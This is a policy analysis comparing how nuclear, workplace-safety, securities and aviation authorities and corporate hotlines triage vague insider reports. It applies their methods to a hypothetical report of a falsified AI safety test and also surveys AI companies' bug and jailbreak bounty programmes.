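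## Records of public authorities with more reports than they can investigate

Public authorities have sorted reports from insiders for decades, and some publish the rules they use. The NRC has particularly detailed rules for vague reports, and its staff must look for the missing facts before they set one aside. Three other authorities are also useful here: the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law; the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which does similar work in Britain; and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which takes tips about financial misconduct. OSHA and the SEC receive far more reports than the NRC and can't give each one as much attention.

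### The NRC's review board

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, or about five a week, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. It received 268 in 2023. Each allegation typically contains one to three separate concerns, which staff evaluate individually. A large AI company could plausibly have a similar workload, so the NRC's methods are easier to copy than those of an authority with tens of thousands of reports.

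Under the NRC directive, an employee who receives an allegation should pass it to an allegation coordinator within five days. A review board then normally meets within 30 days of receipt. A senior manager chairs the board, and the coordinator and at least one other person from the responsible office attend. An investigator and a lawyer should join them if the report alleges deliberate wrongdoing. The board assigns the work, estimates how long it will take, and records its reasons. If the case is still open after six months, the board usually meets again, and then about every four months.

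Until the board first meets, staff generally may not check whether the allegation is true or discuss it with the company concerned. The exception is an "overriding safety issue", meaning an immediate or significant threat to public health, safety or security. In that case, managers can act immediately and hold the board meeting afterwards.

An AI company would need to use that exception often, because a release may be less than 30 days away. It should also let the intake team preserve the test logs before any meeting.

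### Asking the operator for information

The NRC often asks the plant's operator to look into an allegation and report back. The operator has the staff, equipment and documents at hand, and it is responsible for safety in the first place. But unless there is an overriding safety issue, the board generally won't ask if:

- the request would reveal who the reporter is, unless the reporter accepts that risk
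- it could compromise an investigation or inspection
- the allegation is against senior managers or the people who would receive the request
- the information came from another government agency that objects

NRC staff must also make all reasonable efforts to tell the reporter, if they know who it is, before they send the request. The NRC expects the operator to explain how it chose the number of people to interview, what it asked them, and why its samples were large enough. NRC staff then verify part of the answer independently, for example by checking that the documents the operator cites exist and apply.

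These precautions matter because an operator can fail to find the problem. In the Peach Bottom case, a letter writer told the NRC in March 2007 that guards were sleeping on duty, and asked not to be contacted. NRC staff didn't go back for more detail. They passed the allegation to the operator, which found no evidence, and the NRC closed the case that August. In September a television station gave the agency video of guards asleep.

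The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained in 2009 that the NRC's policy was to refer as many allegations as possible to operators, and wanted it to refer as few as possible. The NRC still requests information from operators "whenever possible and appropriate", so it has kept the general approach but added conditions.

An AI company's intake team faces the same problem when it asks a testing contractor, or the company's own testing group, about the stopped test. The team could adopt the NRC's conditions almost unchanged. If "they" might include the head of testing, the team should get the logs from whoever runs the computing systems. If it must ask the contractor, it should request the raw records of every run, because a written assurance would give it nothing to check.

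### What staff try before closing a vague report

When an allegation of wrongdoing is too vague to act on, the NRC board first recommends that staff try to get more information directly from the person who reported it. The board can also ask the agency's investigators to help with interviews, even if nothing yet points to a specific offence. It may then ask the operator for background material, such as procedures or personnel information, without putting the allegation to the operator. Staff typically do this only after trying the person who reported the concern, an inspection or the investigators.

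For the stopped test, the equivalent would be to send the reporter a question, then have a skilled interviewer talk to them if they are willing. The team could then request the testing schedule for both models, which many people might want for ordinary reasons. This order makes sense because each step reveals a little more to the people who might be involved.

Some reporters hold back details because they are afraid. NRC staff should find out what they fear, explain how far the agency can protect their identity, and say that a written confidentiality agreement may be possible. If a reporter still won't give a name or the necessary facts, staff record what they have and invite the person to get in touch later. The reporter can use an agreed code phrase, or a detail only they would know, to show that they are the same person. An AI company without anonymous two-way messaging could do the same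 by telephone.

A reporter may also give contact details but ask the agency not to use them, as in the Peach Bottom case. The NRC now has staff explain the advantages of staying in touch, if necessary by contacting the reporter once more, unless the board decides against it. If the reporter refuses again, staff respect that and send no letters. They contact the reporter again only if they need more information to protect public health and safety. This seems a reasonable compromise for AI companies too, since a person who asks not to be contacted may not realise that the company can't use the report without one more fact.

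Under the NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016), which is older than the current directive, staff are similarly persistent with allegations in the news. If a story names its source but lacks detail, staff try to reach the source and, if they can't, ask the news outlet for contact details or further facts. If the outlet can supply neither, they tell it that there is too little information to review.

The board and the allegation coordinator jointly make the final decision to close a concern for lack of information. The manager responsible for the technical staff must also agree with the basis for closing each concern. This prevents any one person from dismissing a report as too vague, which the Responsible Scaling Officer could effectively do under Anthropic's first policy. At an AI company that receives five reports a week, requiring a second person to sign off on closures would take perhaps an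 hour of that person's time.

### Forecasts and general fears

The NRC responds differently to the many people who contact it during hurricanes and floods to demand that it shut down the reactors in the area. Most of them fear that the storm will cause a safety problem but don't allege a specific one. The NRC doesn't usually treat their messages as allegations. Staff tell them that the agency knows about the situation and is following the operator's preparations.

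The rule works for a storm because everybody knows about the storm and the NRC is already watching the plants. An AI company that copied the rule would exclude many of its most useful reports. For example, a researcher who predicts that monitoring will fail once more people use a system may be the only person who has noticed the weakness. The company could reasonably send a standard reply to a general fear about AI, but only after asking what prompted the fear.

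### Several reports about the same problem

The intake team also has to decide whether similar reports belong together. The NRC lets staff put several people's reports in one file if they concern the same specific technical matter and arrive within a day or two of each other. For example, several workers might report the same guard dozing in a patrol car. If a similar report arrives weeks later, a separate file may be better, so that the new reporter gets a timely acknowledgement and the board reviews the report on schedule. When staff merge reports, they also risk losing or changing a concern that was similar to the others but not identical.

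NRC staff normally keep reports about fear of retaliation separate from one another, because the number of such reports is evidence about the workplace. If three people say that managers disciplined them for raising the same safety issue, the NRC opens three files. An AI company could likewise link two reports about the stopped test in its database without merging them. The investigator would see both, and each reporter would still get an answer to what they had written.

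Counting allegations by site can help an authority decide where to look more closely. A rise in allegations about the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida led the NRC to examine the plant more closely in its annual review. The agency's table *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists 4 allegations for the plant in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 3 in 2025. The NRC reports that it substantiated allegations that staff in the operations department felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. It also reports that, by June 2026, nine of the 35 allegations received since the start of 2022 had been substantiated and had led to regulatory action, although one action can cover several allegations.

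A single complaint as vague as "people here are afraid to speak up" might not justify much work, but an AI company could count such complaints by department and look closer when the number jumps. It should probably keep the counts private, as the NRC does for most licence holders with small workforces.

### What the reporter hears

If the NRC knows who the reporter is, it normally sends a letter within 30 days restating the concerns, so the reporter can correct any misunderstanding before anyone spends weeks on the wrong question. If the case stays open, staff should send an update at least every 180 days, whereas California requires large AI developers to provide monthly updates.

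At the end, the reporter receives a letter with the facts, the evaluation and a conclusion on each concern. If the reporter was right about what happened but wrong that it was a safety problem, staff acknowledge the part that was true and explain why they found no inadequacy. The person who saw a test end early would learn that it did end early and that the plan allowed this. They would probably be more willing to report again than someone told only that the claim was "unsubstantiated".

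For the most sensitive security concerns, the letter repeats the concern but gives no details of the findings. An AI company could do the same with reports about, for example, a model's ability to help with biological weapons. It could still confirm that it had understood the report and finished its review.

If the reporter objects to the outcome, the board must meet again, and the NRC normally replies within 30 days. OpenAI's policy does not describe a way to appeal.

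### Open reports before a licensing decision

The NRC has a procedure for allegations still open when it is about to grant a licence. The responsible office assesses how much each allegation matters for safety and recommends whether to delay or restrict the licence. If possible, it does this at least 30 working days before the operator expects to finish the necessary work. If an allegation bears on the findings the agency has to make, staff consider how likely it is to be true and how much it would matter if it were.

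AI companies could use the same procedure before releasing a model. The intake team would give the people who approve the release a list of open safety reports that might concern it, including held ones, with an estimate of how serious each would be if true. The invented report would be on the list for both models, since nobody knows which one it concerns. The executives could still approve the release, but they would know about the open reports when they did.

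### How often the NRC finds that a concern is true

From 2020 to 2024, the NRC substantiated an average of about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about nuclear materials. In 2024 the shares fell to 18% and 39%, though some of the materials cases were still open.

The NRC's figures are not a reliable starting probability for vague reports at an AI company, because they combine vague reports with precise ones. They also include problems that operators reported themselves, which made up 48% of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024, and an operator usually knows which plant and which document it is talking about. Using the figures would change the decision in the earlier example, where the full search for the stopped test was worth doing only if the report had more than a 21% chance of being true. A team that replaced its own estimate of 14% with the NRC's 22% would order forty days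 of work.

The figures also understate how many concerns were true. By the end of April 2025, the agency had not substantiated any of the retaliation concerns it received in 2024, but most of those that warranted investigation were still under investigation or in mediation. Of the few that had met the initial legal test and been closed, 83% ended because the reporter withdrew.

### OSHA's formal and informal complaints

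OSHA sorts complaints partly by who makes them and in what form. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, current employees and their representatives can request an inspection in writing. They must sign the request and describe the grounds "with reasonable particularity". If OSHA finds reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent danger, or a violation that threatens physical harm, it must inspect as soon as practicable. The employer receives a copy of the complaint, but the employee can ask OSHA to leave their name off it.

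OSHA usually handles other complaints, including most anonymous ones, by telephone or letter. It describes the alleged hazard to the employer and asks the employer to reply in writing within five working days, saying what it found and what it has done. If the employer doesn't reply, or the reply is inadequate, OSHA may inspect the workplace.

The informal route takes little effort, and it works well for a missing guard on a machine, which the employer can fix and photograph. It would work badly for the stopped test, because the employer would be asking its own testing staff whether they had falsified a record, and five days would be enough time to alter the files. An AI company could use a quick written inquiry for faults that nobody has a reason to hide, such as an out-of-date safety dashboard, and search the records first when a report alleges concealment.

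Whether a report is signed is also a poor guide to how serious it is. OSHA can justify its rule because a signed complaint gives an employee a legal right to make the government act. An AI company has no such reason to give anonymous reports lower priority, and its staff may have more reason than most to stay anonymous.

OSHA's workload can also outgrow its resources. The Labor Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that complaints had risen by 15% in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, compared with a similar period in 2019, while inspections had fallen by half. The inspector general concluded that this put workers at greater risk. The figures show that OSHA was relying on responses that take fewer resources than inspections when more people were reporting danger, though they don't identify particular complaints that it closed wrongly.

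### HSE's criteria for choosing cases

HSE doesn't try to investigate every concern. Its Enforcement Policy Statement lists factors for deciding which incidents and complaints to investigate, including the severity and scale of the harm, the seriousness of any breach, the employer's record, and how practical it would be to achieve results. These correspond fairly closely to the harm, probability and cost in the earlier calculation, though HSE doesn't turn them into numbers.

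HSE needs to know the employer, the place and the type of work because it shares enforcement with local councils. Broadly, HSE covers factories, farms and building sites, while councils cover most shops and offices. If someone reports "unsafe wiring at work" without saying where, HSE can't even tell whether the case belongs to it or to a council. HSE can contact an employer about a concern without sending an inspector.

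HSE's factors conflict when a report of a grave danger is vague, because severity favours an investigation and practicality counts against it. An AI company that adopts a similar list should state which factor takes priority at the first step. If it investigates in stages, it could base the first stage on severity alone and consider practicality only in later stages.

### Tips and awards at the SEC

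The SEC received about 25,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024 and gave awards to 47 people. That is roughly one award for every 530 tips, but this ratio doesn't measure how many tips were true. Two people submitted more than 14,000 of the tips. The SEC also pays only when original information leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in sanctions, and the whistleblower has to apply. A true tip therefore earns nothing if the fraud was small or the SEC already knew about it.

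Timing also distorts the ratio, because an enforcement case can take years and most of the people rewarded in 2024 had sent their tips long before. The awards can be large, at 10% to 30% of the money collected (Beri and Baker, 2026, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*). They also attract people with weak information, so even a perfect count of true tips wouldn't apply to a company that pays nothing for them.

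The number of tips is more useful for estimating staffing needs. If reading each tip took 15 minutes, 25,000 tips would occupy three or four people for a year. Spending a week on each would take more than 500 people. Beri and Baker recommend that any future government office for AI whistleblowers have enough staff and money to sift its tips, because handling them well helps to attract more. They concentrate on what makes people come forward, so they don't describe how the sifting should work.

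Agencies can also mishandle detailed reports. In 2009 the SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business between 1992 and 2008 but had never investigated it competently. One complaint listed about thirty warning signs. SEC staff opened inquiries, but they never checked Madoff's supposed trades with an independent third party, which would have exposed the fraud. The equivalent mistake with the stopped test would be to interview the test's manager and accept a plausible explanation without opening the log.

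### How the authorities close cases without a full investigation

The table compares the three American authorities. For OSHA, it covers only requests for an inspection under the formal procedure.

| | Grounds for closing | Who decides | What the reporter is told | What the reporter can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Too little information to reach a conclusion | Review board and allegation coordinator | Reasons by letter, if the reporter is known and accepts letters | Object, after which the board must meet again |
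| OSHA | No reasonable grounds, or the request doesn't meet the formal requirements | Head of the local office | Written notice | Ask a more senior official to review a finding of no reasonable grounds, or submit a corrected request |
| SEC | Broad discretion | Enforcement staff | Usually nothing, because investigations are confidential | Send more information, with no right to a review |

OSHA's rules usefully distinguish between the two grounds. A person whose request lacked a required detail can submit a better one, and the earlier refusal doesn't count against it. An AI company could likewise record "not enough information" separately from "checked and found nothing". Otherwise, a later reader of the file might take the closure of the invented report as evidence that nobody had falsified a test.

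The NRC also lets its investigators end a wrongdoing case partly because they lack the resources to continue. The case then returns to the technical staff, who may inspect the site or question the operator instead. If the staff want to close it as not worth further resources, a regional administrator or office director must decide. This is more honest than calling a report "too vague" when the real problem is a shortage of investigators, and it lets senior managers see the effects of that shortage.

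Every two years, the NRC's allegation adviser assesses how each regional office handles allegations, in order to find mistakes. Each year, a company could have somebody outside the intake team reopen ten randomly chosen reports that were closed without action and spend a day on each. Ten cases wouldn't give a reliable error rate, but even one true report among them would be a strong reason to review the other reports closed without action.

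### Powers that a company lacks

The NRC can inspect a plant, issue a subpoena and withhold a licence. It tells inspectors about open allegations at the sites they visit, without naming who made them, so that inspectors can watch for related problems during other work. Inspectors don't normally reveal that an allegation prompted a question. This provides some of the cover that Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend, because a visit doesn't prove that anybody complained.

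An AI company can do much of this internally. It owns its test logs, can include a suspicious test in a routine audit, and can delay a release without asking anyone. But its intake team works for the same executives whose decisions it may have to question, whereas NRC staff don't work for the plants they regulate. A board that includes someone from outside the product and testing teams would help, though it still wouldn't be independent of the company.

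Contractors are harder to check. Without a contractual right to see their records, the company can only ask the contractor, and one that has falsified a test has good reason to send a reassuring answer. The company should therefore write that right into the contract before testing starts, along with a minimum period for keeping raw logs and permission to make unannounced checks.

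## Records of confidential safety schemes and company hotlines

Regulators such as the NRC read a report mainly to decide whether somebody should investigate it. Confidential safety schemes, which are well established in aviation, collect reports so that other people can learn from them. They don't try to check whether each report is true, so they can get some use out of one that is too vague to investigate. Company hotlines are closer to what an AI company runs, and their operators do measure how often reports turn out to be true.

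### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning those at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon asked NASA to take over, because it expected people to report more freely to an agency that couldn't punish them.

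NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and at first received about 400 reports a month. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, from pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and others. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about the scheme's paperwork, NASA expected about 126,000 reports that year, 85% of them forwarded by airlines from their own reporting forms. Processing them costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report, which is far too little to pay for investigations.

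NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System handles reports. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They put it in a broad category, look for hazards that someone should be told about immediately, and decide how much more work it deserves. They combine reports about the same event into one record. If they choose a report for full analysis, an analyst codes its details using a standard list of terms and may phone the reporter to clarify them. *ASRS Reporting*, a set of slides by Koteskey, an adviser to the scheme's director, gives the example of a drone pilot who reported that managers had wrongly told staff they could fly under an airfield's existing authorisation. In the follow-up call, the pilot confirmed that the authorisation didn't cover their flights.

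NASA then removes the reporter's identity. It sends the top strip of the form, which has the reporter's name and address, back to the reporter as proof of submission. Analysts delete the names of people and companies and any other details that could identify the reporter. After a final check, NASA adds the coded record to a public database and destroys the original. Koteskey writes that the scheme has never revealed a reporter's identity.

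NASA protects reporters very well by destroying the original report, but after that nobody can go back to the reporter for a missing fact. A company with anonymous two-way messaging can still ask.

Most reports don't get the full analysis. Fewer than 20% enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the data. At the 2025 volume, that would be at most about 25,000 a year. For the rest, NASA keeps only the broad categories.

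### Alerts to people who can act

When a report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever is able to fix it, but it cannot force them to act. By April 2026 it had issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

One pilot reported that a concrete area beside a runway at Los Angeles International Airport looked like a taxiway. NASA told the airport, which agreed to enlarge the warning cross painted there and move it closer to the runway. Another reporter, whose engine valve had failed, suspected a manufacturing fault and warned that other valves in use might have it too. NASA sent an alert to the engine's manufacturer and the FAA, even though the warning was based on one broken part.

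Both reporters identified the runway or the part, so NASA knew whom to alert. The invented report about the stopped safety test has no detail that would show whom to alert.

### Limited protection from penalties

The FAA may not use an ASRS report to take action against anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported it to NASA and meet four conditions:

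- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
- the person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it

NASA doesn't process reports of crimes or accidents. It forwards them to the relevant authorities with the reporter's name still attached, and it warns people who use the scheme about this.

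An AI company could make a similar offer to its own staff. An engineer who recorded an unfinished test as a pass by mistake, and reported it within ten days, would face no discipline. These reports would rarely be vague, since people usually know which test they got wrong. The offer wouldn't suit whoever wrote the invented report, who seems to be accusing somebody else, possibly of doing it on purpose. NASA (2021) states in a presentation that the ASRS is not a whistleblowing system, so a company with a similar system would still need a separate channel for misconduct.

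### Reports that are too thin to investigate

NASA's analysts can use a report without proving it. They would read the invented report, categorise it and keep the category. An AI company could record it under "test ended early", "result possibly false" and "unreleased model", and enter "unknown" for the contractor and the date. If a similar report came in later, a search for "test ended early" would find both.

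Entering "unknown" is better than leaving a field blank, because a later reader can tell that the team looked for the fact and didn't find it. The company should also keep the full text of each report, because a phrase that seemed unimportant at first may turn out to identify the test. NASA's internal record of every report from 2008 to 2011 left out the reporter's written account, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. That may make sense with more than 50,000 reports a year, but a company that gets five a week can easily keep every word.

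Matching works less well with few reports. Thousands of pilots use the same airport, so several may report the same confusing sign. But perhaps only four people saw the safety test stop, so a second report may never come. If one does, it adds much less evidence when both reporters are repeating the same rumour, as the earlier calculations showed.

The schemes also try to improve the reports they receive. Koteskey shows pilots an example report with too little information next to an excellent one. An AI company could put a similar pair on its reporting form, which would probably help staff more than a general request for detail.

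The main drawback of coding and storing a report is that an urgent danger may go unchecked. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA doesn't verify reports. NASA leaves that to the airlines, airports and regulators that receive its alerts. At an AI company there may be nobody else to check, so the intake team should at least check a grave report quickly before storing it.

### CROSS and reports from contractors

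Other countries and industries have copied the ASRS. Britain set up a similar scheme for aviation, CHIRP, in 1982. A British scheme for structural engineering followed in 2005 and is now called Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS). The Institution of Civil Engineers and the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) run it jointly. IStructE's *Confidential reporting on structural safety* states that CROSS was modelled on NASA's system.

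CROSS is a useful example for AI companies because building projects involve many separate firms. According to ICE's *CROSS-UK*, anyone working on any structure, at any stage of its life, can report a structural or fire safety issue, however small. A subcontractor's employee can therefore report a problem without going through their employer or the client. OpenAI, by contrast, usually asks contractors' staff to report misconduct to their own employer first.

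A panel of volunteer engineers comments on the reports, and CROSS publishes the reports anonymously with the lessons. *The Formation, Development, and Future of CROSS* (2022) explains that the panel comments without assigning blame and looks for early signs of future failures. A report can be useful to such a panel even if nobody knows which building it concerns, because an engineer may recognise a weakness that other buildings share.

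CROSS-UK gained official status after the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people. The Building Safety Act 2022 requires Britain to have a voluntary reporting system. HSE, as the building safety regulator, appointed CROSS-UK to run it until at least 2028, according to ICE's *CROSS-UK named as the official voluntary occurrence reporting system for building safety*. The system must be independent of the regulator and the government.

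A shared scheme of this kind could help with AI testing contractors that work for several developers. A contractor that cuts tests short for one client may well do so for others, but each developer sees only the reports made to its own channel. TWA's pilots were in a similar position in 1974. The difficulty is that the AI industry has far fewer firms than the building industry, so a published report might identify the contractor, and perhaps the reporter, even without names.

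### Why counts of reports are misleading

The number of reports a scheme receives doesn't measure how common a problem is. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, most likely because the pandemic had grounded many flights, not because flying had become safer.

The number of reports also depends on what people have recently heard about. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research by Gao and colleagues on US commercial aviation, which found that accidents help to predict later changes in voluntary reporting. An AI company might likewise receive more reports about test records after a scandal at a competitor, even if its own testing hadn't changed. The same paper cites interviews with pilots in Greece who gave fear of blame, stigma and career damage as reasons not to report. If that fear varies between airlines, an airline may have the fewest reports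 because its pilots are the most afraid to make them.

Some dangers are never reported. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) notes that ASRS reports are biased towards hazards that somebody noticed and survived. Reports at an AI company would similarly miss a flaw that no test revealed and no employee suspected. Charles Billings, whom Koteskey quotes, thought that incident reports were useful for the insights people gain by studying the written accounts, not because anyone can count them.

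### Stubben and Welch's study of company hotlines

Hotlines at ordinary companies receive allegations as well as safety concerns, and somebody at the company usually investigates. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports made to more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Welch wrote in Security Magazine that NAVEX, which sells hotlines and case-management software, gave the two researchers access to anonymised reports from 2004 to 2017.

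Stubben and Welch looked at how much information each report contained, how extensively managers reviewed it, how long the review took and how it ended. They then compared companies by how actively they used their hotlines, measured partly by the number of reports and the information in them. Companies that used their hotlines more actively had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer lawsuits. In an article for NAVEX Global (2018), they added that these companies were typically more profitable and had been in business longer.

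The study doesn't prove that reports prevent fines or lawsuits. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines a clear return on investment* quotes the researchers, who also found that companies with weaker governance, weaker financial controls or signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less. A well-run company might therefore have both more reports and fewer lawsuits, even if the reports had no effect. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of AI safety, since a dangerous model may cause neither until it is too late to prevent harm.

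*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) used a laboratory experiment to test what happens when a company punishes misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which the paper considers usual in practice. A reporting system may then do more harm than good. It may also make a company look compliant when misconduct is widespread.

The study is better evidence against treating a low number of reports as a success. Stubben and Welch met compliance officers whose executives had set a goal of zero reports, which a company can achieve by not telling staff that the hotline exists. They also found that fast-growing companies used their hotlines less, which may be relevant to AI companies that hire quickly. Welch wrote that second-hand information had proved more credible than people used to think, so an engineer who has only a colleague's word that a test was cut short may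 still be worth listening to.

### NAVEX's latest figures

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports made in 2025 to 4,052 organisations, which together employ about 77 million people. The table gives the figure for the median organisation and the range for the middle 80% of organisations.

| Measure | Median organisation | Middle 80% of organisations |
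|---|---|---|
| Reports made anonymously | 55% | 12% to 84% |
| Anonymous reports whose author came back at least once | 31% | 9% to 53% |
| Reports substantiated | 44% | 8% to 83% |
| Days to close a case | 28 | 9 to 88 |

NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has an interest in presenting them as busy and effective. Its figures cover only customers that received at least ten reports in the year. Most of the reports came from North America, and the largest industries were retail and health care. Safecall (2026), which also runs company hotlines, reports a very similar share of anonymous cases, 56%.

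Organisations also vary widely around the typical figures. NAVEX's figures for different types of allegation imply that only about 28% of all reports were anonymous. The median share across organisations is higher because it counts every organisation equally, and large organisations tend to receive a smaller share of anonymous reports.

For vague reports, the most important figure is the share of reporters who return, which rose from 26% in 2024 to 31% in 2025 but was still below its 2019 peak of 36%. It counts anyone who logged in again, whether or not they answered a question. The earlier calculation for the stopped test assumed a 40% chance that asking would get the test's name, which now looks too high for an anonymous reporter. If half of those who returned knew the name and were willing to give it, the chance would be about 15%. Asking would still save about 30 hours on average, so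 the team should ask but not rely on getting an answer.

About two-thirds of anonymous reporters never return to their report, so the first form is often the company's only chance to get the facts it needs. The form should ask for those facts and let people skip any question.

The typical case took a week longer to close than in 2024. NAVEX warns that some of the cases closed on the same day had only moved to another department, so the true times may be longer.

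NAVEX also measures the delay between an incident and the report, which could help with reports that give no date. In the median organisation, the typical delay was 8 days, or 15 days for accounting matters. An intake team with eighty tests to search could start with those from the two weeks before the report.

### Whether anonymous and thin reports prove true less often

Companies substantiate anonymous reports less often than named ones. In NAVEX's data for 2025, the median substantiation rate was 34% for anonymous reports and 50% for named ones. Part of this gap is unrelated to whether the reporters were right.

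One reason is that people report different things anonymously than they do by name. The table shows some of NAVEX's 24 types of allegation and pools all the reports instead of using the median organisation.

| Type of allegation | Reported anonymously | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy and protection | 8% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
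| Workplace health and safety | 30% | 64% |
| Harassment | 41% | 45% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |

A data leak usually leaves a record, so it is easier to substantiate than discrimination, which often depends on what somebody intended. People report discrimination anonymously much more often than they do data leaks, which lowers the substantiation rate for anonymous reports as a group. If anonymity made no difference within any of the 24 types of allegation, the mix of allegations alone would produce rates of about 49% for anonymous reports and 54% for named ones. That gap is 5 percentage points, compared with 16 between NAVEX's two medians, so the mix probably explains some of the difference but not most of it.

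Investigators can also learn more from a reporter they can interview, and a true report may go unsubstantiated because nobody could ask its author where to look. If investigators trust anonymous reports less, as the experiments suggest, they may not look as hard. In the median organisation, 71% of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of telephone reports, yet companies substantiated 39% of web reports and 33% of telephone reports. Something other than anonymity must matter too, perhaps the chance to write an account carefully and attach documents.

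Closing a report because of the gap would be a mistake. Even if the intake team took the whole gap at face value, anonymity would only halve the odds that a report was true. For the stopped test, the probability would fall from 14% to about 7%. The team would still have good reason to ask the question and do the four-hour log search, though the full search would still not be worth doing.

Much less is known about vague reports, because NAVEX leaves cases closed for "insufficient information" out of its substantiation rate. Suppose a company received 100 anonymous reports, closed 30 for that reason, and substantiated 34% of the other 70, or about 24. Even if every finding was correct, between 24 and 54 of the 100 reports could be true, because the 30 it set aside might all be false or all be true. The 34% therefore can't serve as the starting probability that a vague report is true.

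An AI company could collect better evidence from its own cases. The intake team would record which facts each report lacked on arrival, whether the reporter later supplied them, and what the investigators found. After a few years, the company could compare reports that arrived without a model's name with those that had one. The comparison would also need to include a random sample of the vague reports that the team would otherwise have closed.

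## Reports to AI companies from outside researchers and users

AI companies also hear about safety problems from security researchers, users and outside evaluators. The companies usually expect these people to demonstrate the problem, and often close a report if they can't reproduce what it describes. This works fairly well for software flaws, but it would exclude the report about the stopped safety test.

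### How outside reports arrive

A researcher who finds a security flaw can report it to the company's security contact or through its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. Companies often run bounties through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd. Users who get a dangerous answer from a model can send it to a feedback form or a safety email address. Companies also invite external evaluators to test models, often before release.

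Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical flaws in the company's internet-facing systems, but excludes contractors' systems and compromises involving an insider. Anthropic asks people to email safety issues and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) separately, with enough detail to replicate them. OpenAI says on its security bounty page that model safety issues fit badly in a bounty because they aren't discrete bugs that it can fix directly. It sends people to a form about model behaviour instead. But in March, OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty for some safety problems. Google's bounty for its AI products excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, although Google encourages people to report them by other means.

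| Bounty | What it accepts | What the reporter must show | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security | Technical flaws in its systems | Steps to reproduce the flaw and a working demonstration | Jailbreaks and harmful answers |
| Anthropic, model safety | Jailbreaks that extract detailed information on biological threats | That the method works across many questions | Jailbreaks that work only on particular questions |
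| OpenAI, security | Security flaws in listed services | A security effect that OpenAI can verify | Jailbreaks and false answers |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked AI agents, leaked company information, evasion of account bans | For a hijacked agent, that the attack works at least half the time | Most jailbreaks |
| Google, AI products | Security flaws and abuse, including harmful actions by an AI system | Enough for Google to judge, with a reward up to 20% higher or lower for report quality | Jailbreaks and alignment issues |

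Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of questions. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI's bounty excludes model behaviour, and found no public bounty at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

None of these bounties is meant for complaints about the company's own staff. A former employee or a contractor's tester might still use one to report a falsified test, because it is the only address they can find. OpenAI's two bounty teams already forward misdirected reports to each other. They could also forward allegations about staff to the intake team instead of closing them as out of scope.

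External evaluators see more than other outsiders but work under tighter conditions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators test early versions of a model and the final candidate, and that the longest continuous access it had given was two to three weeks. Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release findings. Google DeepMind said it protects evaluators' methods by not logging or keeping their inputs and the model's outputs, though some evaluators agree to share them. If an evaluator reports an alarming answer but leaves out the prompt, Google DeepMind may have no log to search, so it should ask for the prompt immediately, while the evaluator still has access to the model. Employees may hesitate to take a concern to an evaluator because OpenAI has fired researchers who say it punished them for working with outsiders.

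### A standard form for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard report and follow agreed rules of engagement, which should make flaws easier to submit, reproduce and triage. Companies would accept reports of a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to the other companies and users the flaw might affect.

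Companies have already adopted parts of this. Anthropic promises not to sue people who make a good-faith effort to follow its disclosure policy, although it alone decides whether they did. OpenAI offers similar protection, including for research on model behaviour. Anthropic also lists what a security report should contain at a minimum, and the table applies that list to the invented report.

| What Anthropic asks for | What the invented report gives |
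|---|---|
| Type and severity | A false test record, severity unknown |
| Technical details | Blank |
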